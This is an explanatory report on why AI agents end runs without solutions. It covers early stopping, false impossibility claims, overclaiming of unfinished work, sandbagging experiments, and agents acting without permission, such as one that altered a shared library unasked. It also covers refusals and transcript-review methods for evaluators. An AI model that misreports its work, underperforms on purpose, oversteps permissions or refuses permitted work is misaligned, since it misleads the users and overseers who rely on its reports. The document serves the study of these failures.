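# Whether AI Models Give Up Too Early or Understate Their Difficulties, and What One Failed Attempt Shows

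## The ways a run can end without a solution

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an instruction, calls tools such as a command line or a file editor, reads the results, and continues until something ends the loop. Researchers and companies test agents by counting how many tasks they solve, and they often treat the count as a measure of what the model can do. Failures are the least reliable part of that measure. An agent may fail because the task is beyond the model's ability, but it can also fail because the model stops with most of its allowance unused, the surrounding software cuts it off, or the task as set is impossible. Some agents also report success on unfinished work, so the failure looks like a success until someone checks.

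### One attempt, from instruction to end

Suppose a developer has a small program that prints invoices, and it crashes on certain dates. The developer asks an agent to make all forty tests pass, and to use the copy of the date library in the folder "vendor" because the machine has no internet connection.

A piece of software called the scaffold takes this instruction, adds a description of the available tools, and sends both to the model. The scaffold consists of the loop, the standing prompts, the tools, any memory, and the rules for ending a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, while *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. Under either usage, anyone who tests an agent is testing the model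 and this software together.

The model requests a test run. The scaffold runs the tests and returns the output, which shows that thirty-seven pass and three fail. The model requests the source file, changes two lines and runs the tests again, and now only one fails. The transcript is the full log of instructions, model text, tool calls and tool results. A run is the whole attempt, from the instruction to the end.

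Two limits on a run are counted in tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. It has to hold the model's output as well as its input, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The token budget is the total text a run may use before the scaffold cuts it off, and it can be many times larger than the window. The budget was 2.5 million tokens per run for the hacking exercises in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

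A run can outlast its context window through compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary when the window is nearly full. According to the guide to Anthropic's *agent loop*, the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation. Suppose this happens during the run on the invoice program. The summary records the edits and the remaining failure but omits the remark about the "vendor" folder. The model then tries to download the library, fails to connect three times, and writes that the last test cannot pass without internet access.

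That message contains no tool call, and in the coding agents of both Anthropic and OpenAI such a message ends the loop. Other scaffolds respond with a continue prompt. The one at the UK AI Security Institute inserts a line such as "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" whenever the model stops acting. The invented run has no such prompt. The verifier is whatever test, proof checker or judge decides whether an answer is correct. Here it is the set of forty tests, and one of them fails. This is an early stop, because the task was unsolved and budget remained. The agent has also made a false impossibility claim, because the library was one folder away.

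### Other endings for the same task

If the summary had kept the remark, the agent might have solved the task, or it might have written a repair that passes the tests it can see but fails others that the developer holds back. Of all the failures, a wrong answer like this bears most directly on ability, because the agent made a full attempt that was not good enough. Such errors seem to be a large share of failures in some settings. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, reasoning errors account for 37.7% of the runs that finished with a wrong result, trouble with retrieval and tools for 36.3%, and stopping too early for 8.6%.

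A model can stop early without having hit an obstacle. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a run in which Qwen3.7-Max, given a multi-stage research task, wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and asked for its next instruction. The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The model had written no experiment code, though nothing prevented it from doing so.

An agent overclaims when it reports work as more complete or more successful than it is. The invoice agent would overclaim if it stopped at the same point as before, with one test still failing, and wrote that it had fixed the program and everything passes. It would also overclaim if it listed the two tests it repaired and left out the third. To guard against both, Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent can end by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome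 is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Failed runs often end with the agent falsely claiming to have completed the task. Of the 71 failures in *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, 64 ended with such a claim, six ran out of steps without one, and the model provider's content filter stopped the last. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), where agents work across several devices, the agent declared the task complete in 58.3% of failed runs and exhausted its budget in the other 41.7%. The split varied by model, with exhausted budgets accounting for 61.9% of failures for Qwen3.7-Plus and 39.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

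These counts may include honest errors as well as concealment, because the two look the same in the record when an agent submits its work by declaring it complete. An agent may also be wrong because it never checked. In *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), state-changing operations returned an unclear status on the first call, so the agent could not know whether the operation had taken effect. In 235 of the 310 runs where this happened, the agent neither successfully queried the result nor successfully retried. A report written after such a run can be false without the agent knowing that anything went wrong.

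The agent could instead keep going. With the library within reach, another attempt may succeed, but if the budget runs out first, the scaffold cuts off a run that was perhaps close to a solution. A run can also be cut off after the work is done. In *CURA*, a small model hit the 100-step limit in 147 runs, 15 of which the verifier scored as correct. The stronger agent in the same study tended instead to stop early and claim success.

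Suppose, though, that the developer forgot to put the library in the folder. The agent has no permitted way to get it, so it should end the run by reporting that. Continuing anyway is over-persistence, and so is breaking a limit the user set, for instance by searching the machine for an administrator's password to open a connection.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that adds twelve kinds of obstacles to repair tasks a coding agent could solve. Some obstacles, such as source files that the agent has no permission to change, need outside help, while others, such as a command that fails once, clear on a retry. For each obstacle that does not clear by itself, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must observe to have good reason to conclude what is wrong, then found the step in each run at which the agent had observed it. Where outside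 help was needed, agents had this evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

The same experiment produced the opposite error, which Chen and colleagues call premature handoff. When they added a tool for passing the task to a human, ten runs handed over an empty repair because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. If only outcomes are scored, an agent that stops too soon and one that goes on too long both get zero.

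| What the agent does | The task is solvable | The task is not solvable as set |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and says that the task cannot be done | Early stop with a false impossibility claim | Correct report |
| Stops and says that the work is done | Solved, if true; otherwise a wrong answer or overclaiming | Overclaiming, whether or not the agent noticed the obstacle |
| Continues until the limit | Cut off by the budget | Over-persistence |

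"Solvable" in the table means solvable by this agent, with the tools and permissions it has. A person who can change the file permissions could make the repairs that are blocked in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Cases in the right-hand column are also too common for a tester to ignore. The task set in *CURA* contains 27 tasks that cannot be done, and a separate check at the start correctly refused 20 of them without refusing any feasible task. The agent attempted the remaining seven, at 2.8 times the usual cost each, and claimed to have completed all of them.

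Two endings are not in the table because they concern neither effort nor judgment about the task. One is refusal, where the model declines to take part, usually because the request resembles something its developer forbids. The other is a broken task, where the instructions may omit something the verifier requires, or the verifier may reject good answers. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the most common reason is a fault in the task. The company's example is CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results, on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One fault was a verifier that marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear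 how much the repairs and the new scaffold each contributed, but the 53-point gain did not come from any change to the model.

The software records some of these endings automatically. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a refusal, a response that hit its length limit and a full context window. A response that the model chose to end gets the code "end_turn". That response can be a true or false report of success, or a correct or mistaken statement that the task is impossible, so an evaluator can't use the code to distinguish these cases. The research run that stopped after 65 seconds also got this code.

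### Overstating difficulty and understating it

Giving up and overclaiming mislead developers and evaluators in opposite ways. If a model gives up and reports that the last test cannot pass without internet access, the developer thinks the task is harder than it is, and may drop it or pay someone to do it. If the model reports that everything passes, the developer thinks the task is easier than it is, and learns of the remaining crash from a customer. An evaluator underestimates a model that gives up, and overestimates one that overclaims for as long as the evaluator relies on its word. Even when the verifier catches the false claim, a report that leaves out the difficulties doesn't show where the work got stuck.

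One model can have both habits. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in which the models made up poor excuses for stopping early and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. Both can happen in a single run, when the agent skips the hardest part of the job as if it were out of reach and then writes a report that barely mentions it. The account is based on one researcher's experience, mostly with unusually large or hard-to-check tasks, and gives no rates. It still shows that a low rate of one fault in a model doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other.

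Both habits differ from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as intentional underperformance that hides a model's true capabilities, often to avoid further oversight. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is sceptical of this kind of research, describes two of the standard experiments. In one, researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly wherever a right answer might give away dangerous information, and it did so on questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right; its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In sandbagging, the low score serves a purpose. An agent that abandons an invoice program gains nothing by looking weak, and Redwood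 Research's post attributes early stops and overselling to habits picked up in training, not to intentional sabotage. The difference is hard to detect from outside. On multiple-choice questions, a score well below chance can show that a model knows the answers and avoids them, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, although the small models in that study, when told to underperform, favoured certain answer positions instead. This check can't be used on a failed repair job, because there is no chance level for comparison.

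### Failed runs as evidence of ability

People often draw conclusions about capability from failed runs. A company decides that a model cannot handle its code, or an evaluator reports that a model cannot yet carry out some dangerous task, and others rely on the finding. Such conclusions conflate two things that Reid and colleagues distinguish: whether a system can succeed under given conditions, and whether it succeeds consistently when the trial is repeated. The first is a model's reach, the tasks it can solve at all, and the second is its reliability on those tasks. Evaluators therefore report both pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs does. One failure lowers the estimate of reliability somewhat, but it provides little evidence about reach unless the evaluator also knows how the run ended.

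The invoice program shows why. Anthropic's scaffold has a file for standing instructions, which it sends to the model again with every request, so compaction cannot remove them. If the developer had put the remark about the "vendor" folder there, the information about the library would still have been in the agent's context at the last test, and the agent might well have finished. If so, the original run was a spurious failure, meaning one that a small change in the set-up would remove. Finding such changes is part of elicitation, in which an evaluator adjusts prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets to bring out what a model can do.

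The UK AI Security Institute ran nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 hacking exercises, ten times each. In about 30% of one model's runs, nearly every message was an apology and a refusal. The model usually entered these through the tool for submitting answers, and the scoring software marked them as wrong. In the scores, these runs looked the same as failed attempts, and only the transcripts showed that the model had not attempted the tasks. The institute concluded that it could not comment on whether the model was able to solve them.

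## What users and researchers have seen deployed models do

Most of the evidence on whether agents stop early on real projects, as opposed to benchmark tasks, comes from users' own reports. The most detailed is Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post from Redwood Research on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It draws on large projects in which Greenblatt often left the agents to work alone.

### Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

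In one fairly small project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and run some further tests. The reversal curse is the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that need "B is A". Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that it was working autonomously and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project, or did less than instructed, and left this out of its report.

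Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start other work while it waits for something, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a plan, then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of that, again without mentioning the rest.

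When asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the models usually admitted at once that they had not. Greenblatt takes this as a sign that the model may at some level have known about the gap when it wrote its report, but is unsure. A more innocent explanation is that the question leads the model to compare the instructions with its work for the first time. Anecdotes can't show which explanation is right, and controlled measurements of self-assessment are better suited to the question.

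The models usually gave no reason for skipping parts of a task until a second agent reviewed the work and objected. Their reasons were then that the missing part was future work or a known limitation, or that there had been no time for it, although nobody had set a time limit. If Greenblatt gave the agent a budget, it used that as an excuse too. In other runs, Greenblatt set exact criteria for stopping, and the agent checked them, found them unmet and stopped anyway. The agents stopped this way after a stretch without progress, and Greenblatt thought they would have made more if they had continued. One safeguard let the agent finish only after it declared the task thoroughly complete, but it sometimes declared this falsely.

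When Greenblatt questioned Opus 4.5 about an invented time limit, the model said it had been looking for an excuse to exit. Greenblatt gives this answer little weight because the model probably can't observe its own workings well enough to explain its behavior much better than another model reading the transcript could.

The Redwood Research post also reports that when a result was difficult but, in Greenblatt's judgement, probably achievable, the models often said it was impossible or blamed a fundamental obstacle that was not clearly there. Sometimes the obstacle was real. Greenblatt almost never saw a model say that it might have done a poor job. The models either reported success or blamed the failure on something outside their control.

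Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt credits this mainly to its larger context window and only partly to better habits. Opus 4.6 also cheated more, meaning that it got good scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the task. However, Greenblatt started giving the models a different kind of work at about the time of the switch, which may account for some of both differences.

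### Other users' reports

Several people who replied to Greenblatt had seen similar behaviour. One programmer wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 would break a test and then claim, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. The programmer had also never seen it complete a reorganisation that touched more than about a hundred places in the code.

This programmer's third complaint was that Opus 4.6 would identify the correct fix for a design problem, call it too large or too much work, and apply a patch that left the cause in place. When the programmer made it undo the patch, it carried out the correct fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. Of these reports, this is the best evidence that a model exaggerated a task's difficulty, because the user then saw the same model do the work.

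Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is less sloppy than Anthropic's models and oversells its work less, but is also less competent at tasks with loose specifications or results that are hard to check. Greenblatt suspects these differences are connected. If Anthropic trained its models more heavily on work that is hard to grade, that may have made them better at it but also more prone to making their work look better than it is. Both the comparison and the explanation are tentative because they rest on other people's impressions.

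Other users described the opposite fault, in which models went ahead without permission. A developer of weather-forecasting models asked Opus 4.6 for a script and mentioned that it would run on another machine. The model prepared to launch it on the current one. Another time, the model proposed a new round of calculations and asked for approval. The developer wrote only "bye for now I'm busy", and the model took this as permission. A colleague's agent, apparently running Opus 4.5, found that a software library lacked a feature. It copied the library, changed the shared main version and reinstalled it without asking. The developer suggested that companies had trained models not to give up because early agents gave up so often, and had overcorrected.

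Anthropic found more serious cases of this kind when it investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents. It identified two recurring problems. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet. A model family can evidently stop too soon on a long research project and push too hard in a hacking exercise, so "persistent" and "lazy" are poor descriptions of a model unless the kind of task is specified.

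None of these reports gives the total number of runs. A fault that turns up several times a week might affect a tenth of a heavy user's runs or a hundredth, and people whose agents finished the job have less reason to write about it. The observers are also few, and Greenblatt expects that someone who works closely with an agent on ordinary programming would see these faults much less. An employee of an AI company replied that Greenblatt's way of using models brings out the faults more reliably than most uses the employee had seen, but that the post had still raised the employee's estimate of how common they are. The reports are good evidence that the behaviours exist and of what they look like, but they can't be used to estimate what share of failed runs were early stops.

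### Possible causes of early stopping

Greenblatt has proposed several causes, and people who replied have added others. Most of these causes start from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and high scores from a grader strengthen the behaviour that earned them. The causes would make runs stop in different places, so they can be compared with what users saw.

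The most specific explanation is that models learn to avoid compaction. Suppose the training scaffold could not compact and cut off any run that filled the context window. A model would score better by wrapping up just before the limit than by being cut off mid-task, so it would learn to wrap up early. It might carry this habit into scaffolds that do compact, particularly if compaction tends to damage the work. If so, its stops should cluster just below the limit and move when the limit moves.

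Opus 4.5 fits the hypothesis that models stop early to avoid compaction well. Its window holds 200,000 tokens, and on big tasks Greenblatt saw many runs end right before it was full. Opus 4.6 has a window of 1 million tokens, but its stops tended to come at roughly 500,000 to 700,000. That is too early for a model avoiding an imminent compaction, and too late for one that has simply kept its predecessor's habit of finishing by 200,000. Greenblatt suggests that Opus 4.6 may have learned the habit in training runs with shorter contexts than it has in use. This could be right, but it weakens the hypothesis, which then predicts a stop at whatever length the training happened to use. Greenblatt's scaffold also kept most runs well away from the million-token limit, so there are few observations of what Opus 4.6 does close to it.

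A penalty on length would work differently. If training subtracts from the score for every extra token, minute or dollar, the model learns to stop once further work is unlikely to gain more than the penalty takes away. This is harmless as long as the penalty matches what the user wants. But Greenblatt often wants an agent to keep working for small gains, and a model trained mainly on shorter tasks would give up on those too early. Under this explanation, models should stop after a lot of work or when progress slows, wherever the context window ends. That fits Opus 4.6 and the runs in which an agent was improving a score, got stuck for a while and quit, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 stops so close to its limit.

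Anthropic's advice on a newer model gives some further support to the idea that models stop early because of pressure to save tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has an effort setting that lets developers control how much it thinks and how many tokens it uses. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model is more likely to stop early at lower effort levels. Pressure to save tokens predicts this, whereas avoidance of compaction predicts the opposite, because a low-effort run fills the context window more slowly. However, the setting is meant to make the model use fewer tokens, and taking that too far is not quite the same as a habit left over from training penalties.

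Agents may also stop early without having any drive to stop. An agent has many chances to decide that a task is done. If it wrongly continues, it can correct the mistake at the next chance, but if it wrongly stops, the run is over. If an agent has a 1% probability of wrongly stopping at each of 200 independent chances, it gets through all of them with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so 87% of runs would end early. If this explanation is right, stops should be spread over the whole run and should be more common in longer tasks. Greenblatt does see the problem most in large tasks that nobody has divided into pieces, but the cluster of stops near Opus 4.5's limit doesn't fit the prediction that stops would be spread out.

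Greenblatt doubts that this asymmetry explains most of the effect, for two reasons. Agents stopped early even when told very explicitly to be thorough, and plain unreliability should also produce agents that are absurdly thorough, which Greenblatt had not seen. The second reason seems weaker, because agents do sometimes do too much, though under different conditions. Opus 4.6 spent too much time on unproductive steps when Greenblatt gave it a long checklist to complete before finishing, and the weather developer's agents kept acting when they should have waited.

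Where several agents work on one project, a false belief that the work is finished can spread through their notes. One agent finishes its part and writes that the whole project is complete and in good shape. Later agents read this and stop, sometimes despite evidence to the contrary. Greenblatt has often seen this happen. But Opus 4.5 also stopped early in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool with its default settings, where there were no shared notes to read, so such notes can worsen the problem but don't fully explain it. Greenblatt doesn't know why the opposite belief, that much work remains, doesn't spread in the same way. The reason may be that agents exaggerate their progress much more often than they understate it, so most of the errors that later agents could copy would lead them to stop.

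Companies also train models not to repeat themselves endlessly, and a model might generalise from this to leaving any situation in which it seems to be stuck. Models should then stop after repeated failures, however long or short the session has been. Greenblatt's agents that quit after a stretch without progress fit this explanation. So does another user's impression that Claude misbehaves mostly when setbacks and negative feedback have put it in a demoralised state in which everything looks impossible. But nothing had gone wrong in the asynchronous conversion when the model left out the interruptions. And in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, agents that had met an obstacle they could not remove went on for dozens of tool calls, where a general tendency to leave should have shown up.

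The last proposed cause is incomplete grading. One person who replied had heard that training environments commonly check only some of what they ask the model to do. A model trained this way loses nothing by skipping the unchecked parts, and it may gain if an attempt at them could visibly fail. This explanation predicts which parts a model will skip, without reference to how many tokens the run has used. It fits the omissions better than any of the other proposed causes. Opus 4.5 typically skipped the harder parts and those that a program could not easily check, and in the asynchronous conversion it left out exactly the work that the existing tests did not cover.

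Another user's account gives this a little indirect support. The user had heard from a supplier of training environments that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of these behaviours. When the company released Claude Opus 4.7, a few days after Greenblatt's post, the user found it better at completing whole tasks. If the rules made grading stricter, we would expect roughly this improvement, though the new model differs from the old one in many other ways.

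The observations suggest at least two mechanisms. Partial grading can explain which parts the models skip, and something sensitive to length or to the context window can explain when they stop. To distinguish a length penalty from avoidance of compaction, someone would have to give one model the same task with context windows of different sizes and see whether it stops at a different point. Greenblatt's comparison can't separate the two because it changed the model, the window and the work at the same time.

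### The late-2026 models

In the post, Greenblatt estimates a 70% chance or so that within a year the faults it describes will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. Greenblatt was more confident about large improvements in early stopping than in overselling. The forecast applies to tasks that are as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because these faults appear mostly near the limit of what a model can do.

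The year ends in April 2027, and much of the evidence so far points to improvement. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities and risks. In the card's test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, Fable 5 had a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a large drop in something close to overclaiming, but Sonnet 4.6 is not one of the models Greenblatt wrote about. Greenblatt had also warned that companies improve on the measures they track without necessarily improving on the hardest work.

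Customers have reported progress too. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) profiles Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Alberti has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, and Fable 5 is the first that Alberti would trust to run overnight. Alberti's experience makes this useful evidence about early stops, although Anthropic chose to publish it on its own product site. For the next version, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists long tasks the model completed in testing before release, including formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. These examples show that the model can keep working for a long time. But a proof checker can verify a formal proof, so the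 most impressive example is the kind of work where Greenblatt expected the least trouble.

Early stopping still happens, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. On long tasks with many steps, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, more often at low and medium effort. It may close with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, or it may stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. The first two endings differ from what Greenblatt described because the user can see that the work is unfinished. This is a real improvement for someone who depends on the report, although an unattended run still ends without a solution. The guide also covers agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work.

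*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) is a weaker source, but it reports a much worse figure. It cites Anthropic's system card as showing that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Research projects are close to the work Greenblatt had in mind, so the figure counts heavily against the forecast if it describes open-ended research under normal settings. Its meaning depends on what the tests asked for and what counted as an experiment, which can't be determined from a secondhand percentage.

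A model may also do poorly at AI research because its developer has deliberately limited it. In late November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic employee who runs the company MagicPath, wrote that Claude models try to sabotage research at every stage. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that other developers complained of scrambled data, wrong code and refusals. Anthropic denied any hidden interference. It said the developers were running into limits it had disclosed, which it had applied in training to a narrow set of skills for building frontier models.

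KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a developer who compared a model that Claude had been looking after, at 24,000 training steps, with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. The developer then had Gemini audit other projects, and it reported that Claude had actively decided to slow down the developer's tools. This is weak evidence of intent. Two agents can train a model differently without either sabotaging it, and Greenblatt had noticed that asking a model to look for problems sometimes leads it to assume that there is one. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and pointed to ordinary mistakes and excessive caution. He acknowledged that for two days after the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had applied safeguards that users could not see to some research on language models.

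What a failed run shows depends on which of these explanations is true. If training removed a skill, the failure shows a real limit of the released model. If the model was too cautious or stopped out of habit, it might have succeeded under other instructions. Invisible safeguards are worse for an evaluator than either, because the results then reflect both the model and a filter, and the transcript may not show that a filter was involved.

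The evidence on early stopping in use comes almost entirely from people who work with Claude and from Anthropic's own documents, so it gives no basis for ranking GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 above or below Claude. Schirano's workaround is to send research tasks to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon, from the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, but one user's preference doesn't show how often those models stop early.

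Models' claims about the quality of their work remain doubtful where checking is hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific planning. According to the card, the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but poorly calibrated about novelty, and it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Honestly misjudging novelty is a different fault from falsely claiming to have finished, but it fits Greenblatt's expectation that overselling would last longest on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

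With about four months left, the stronger version of the forecast has not come true, since Anthropic still advises developers on how to handle early stops in its newest model. The 70% version looks more likely than not to hold for programming and other work that a computer can check. It could still fail for open-ended research. Testing that would require giving a late-2026 model, at high effort, projects as hard for it as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.5, and counting the runs that stop early.

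## Reading transcripts to find out why a run ended

The stop code that the software attaches to a model's last message can be the same whether the model finished the job or abandoned it, so someone has to read the transcript to find out why a run failed. An October 2025 study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series shows how much a table of scores can leave out.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

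The institute's nine models, released in 2024 and 2025, came from two developers, and the researchers labelled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. In each of the 71 hacking exercises, the agent had to find a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted every exercise ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, overran its context window or used up its 2.5 million tokens, and the agent could guess as often as it liked. Whenever the agent sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue, so a model couldn't end a run by giving up. A model that gave up kept answering these prompts until it reached a limit, and its run ended in the same way as one in which the agent had kept working until the limit.

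The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The researchers then read a sample of failed transcripts from ten puzzles. Some models refused outright. Others (A1, B2 and B3) made an attempt and then stopped working on the task. They claimed that it was impossible, asked the user for help, gave the user directions, or summarised their progress and called no more tools. In one such message, which opened with "My dearest friend", A1 said that it could not go on without access to the program files. This claim was false if A1 could have reached the files, but correct if they were missing and the task was therefore broken.

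Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's were bunched near 800, and these were the runs full of apologies and refusals. B4 called the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents did so in fewer than 50%. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages, with a median of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten puzzles that no model solved, their messages grew longer as the run went on, and the long messages tended to appear where the tool calls stopped. The Institute interpreted this as a sign of resignation.

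Finally, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, check messages from a subset of the transcripts for certain statements. On ten unsolved puzzles, 20 to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a claim that the task could not be solved with the information provided, a request for more information, or instructions for the user. These percentages can't be read as shares of runs, because a model that resigns early and then answers hundreds of continue prompts may claim each time that the task can't be solved.

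The newest models, A4 and B5, almost never said they were giving up. For A4 this is good evidence that it kept working, because it also called tools in nearly every message. The evidence on B5 is weaker, because the scan for these statements covered only visible commentary, and more than 75% of B5's commentary messages were empty. B5 also did not attempt everything. A phrase search found a standard refusal in 10% of its transcripts and a notice about the developer's usage policy in 31%.

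### What studies of later models report

All nine models are now more than eighteen months old, so these rates are out of date. More recent studies suggest that models openly give up in only a minority of failures, at least on some kinds of work.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. An agent could end a run by declaring that it was done or that it had failed; otherwise the run continued to a limit. Only a minority of failed runs ended with a declaration of failure. Most ended with a declaration of success that the verifier rejected, or at the turn limit. Every task had a reference solution, so an agent that declared failure was giving up on a task that could be solved. In some of the runs that reached the limit, the agent may have stopped making useful attempts, as the resigned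 models in the British study did.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) covers a narrower situation, in which the agent's tools return errors. It classes 26.7% of failed runs as early abandonment and 48.6% as ineffective continuation, where the agent keeps calling tools without recovering. But "early abandonment" here includes runs that returned an invalid answer. The cutoff between few and many calls after an error is the sample median, so the sizes of the groups depend partly on that choice. Some of the models are also older, such as GPT-4o. The 26.7% therefore can't be used as a general rate of giving up.

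### How to review a set of transcripts

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that draws on the practice of several evaluators, including the British institute, its American counterpart and the non-profit METR. Their running example is a set of hacking challenges on which a model scored lower than they had expected.

A random sample of failures is a reasonable place to start, but some runs are more likely than others to reveal a problem. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading runs of very different lengths, runs that came close to a limit, runs on tasks that the same model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and failures on easy tasks by a model that solves harder ones. The reviewer should read some transcripts in full, but for the rest, the start and the end are often enough to show whether the agent was still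 working when the run ended.

Next, without using a second model, the reviewer plots the length of every run, the share of messages with a tool call, and the point of the last real command. If the scaffold prompts the model to continue, a run that stopped early ends in a long stretch of text with no commands. B4's refusals were visible in a plot like this before anyone had counted them.

Searching for phrases also takes little effort. "Command not found" or "permission denied" suggests trouble with the tools, and "I'm sorry" suggests a refusal. When Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals differently. A phrase search can show that a problem exists, but it is a poor way to measure how common the problem is.

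To find out why a run ended, evaluators use a scanner, a second model that reads transcripts and assigns labels. The UK AI Security Institute got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time than by scanning whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30. Dubois and colleagues gave their scanner the whole transcript because a model may refuse at first and comply later. A single message is enough to establish that a model said a task was impossible, but evaluators need the whole run to see whether it then carried on. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking the scanner to explain its reasoning before labeling and to cite the messages it relied on, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

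A scanner also needs to know what the agent was asked to do and what it had to work with. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of models that judge computer-use runs, Qwen 3.6 27B saw the runs without their instructions and classified 98.9% as successful. It did so just as often when the researchers had swapped in runs from other tasks. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), 336 of the 1,024 test items were requests for information that the agent's tool did not provide, so an agent that said it could not help was right. A judge that had not seen the tool's description labelled such answers unfaithful. A human checked ten of these labels and confirmed none of them. A scanner that lacks this information may therefore count honest reports as false claims of impossibility.

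The last step is to compare the scanner's labels with human ones. Dubois and colleagues did this on 400 runs labelled by one researcher, and the scanner chose the right one of four labels 99.0% of the time. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some models had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. The categories didn't explicitly cover this, so the researchers extended the definition of "indirect refusal" to include it. The 99.0% figure predates that change, so it shows that a scanner can recognise refusals but is much weaker evidence of how well one recognises early stops.

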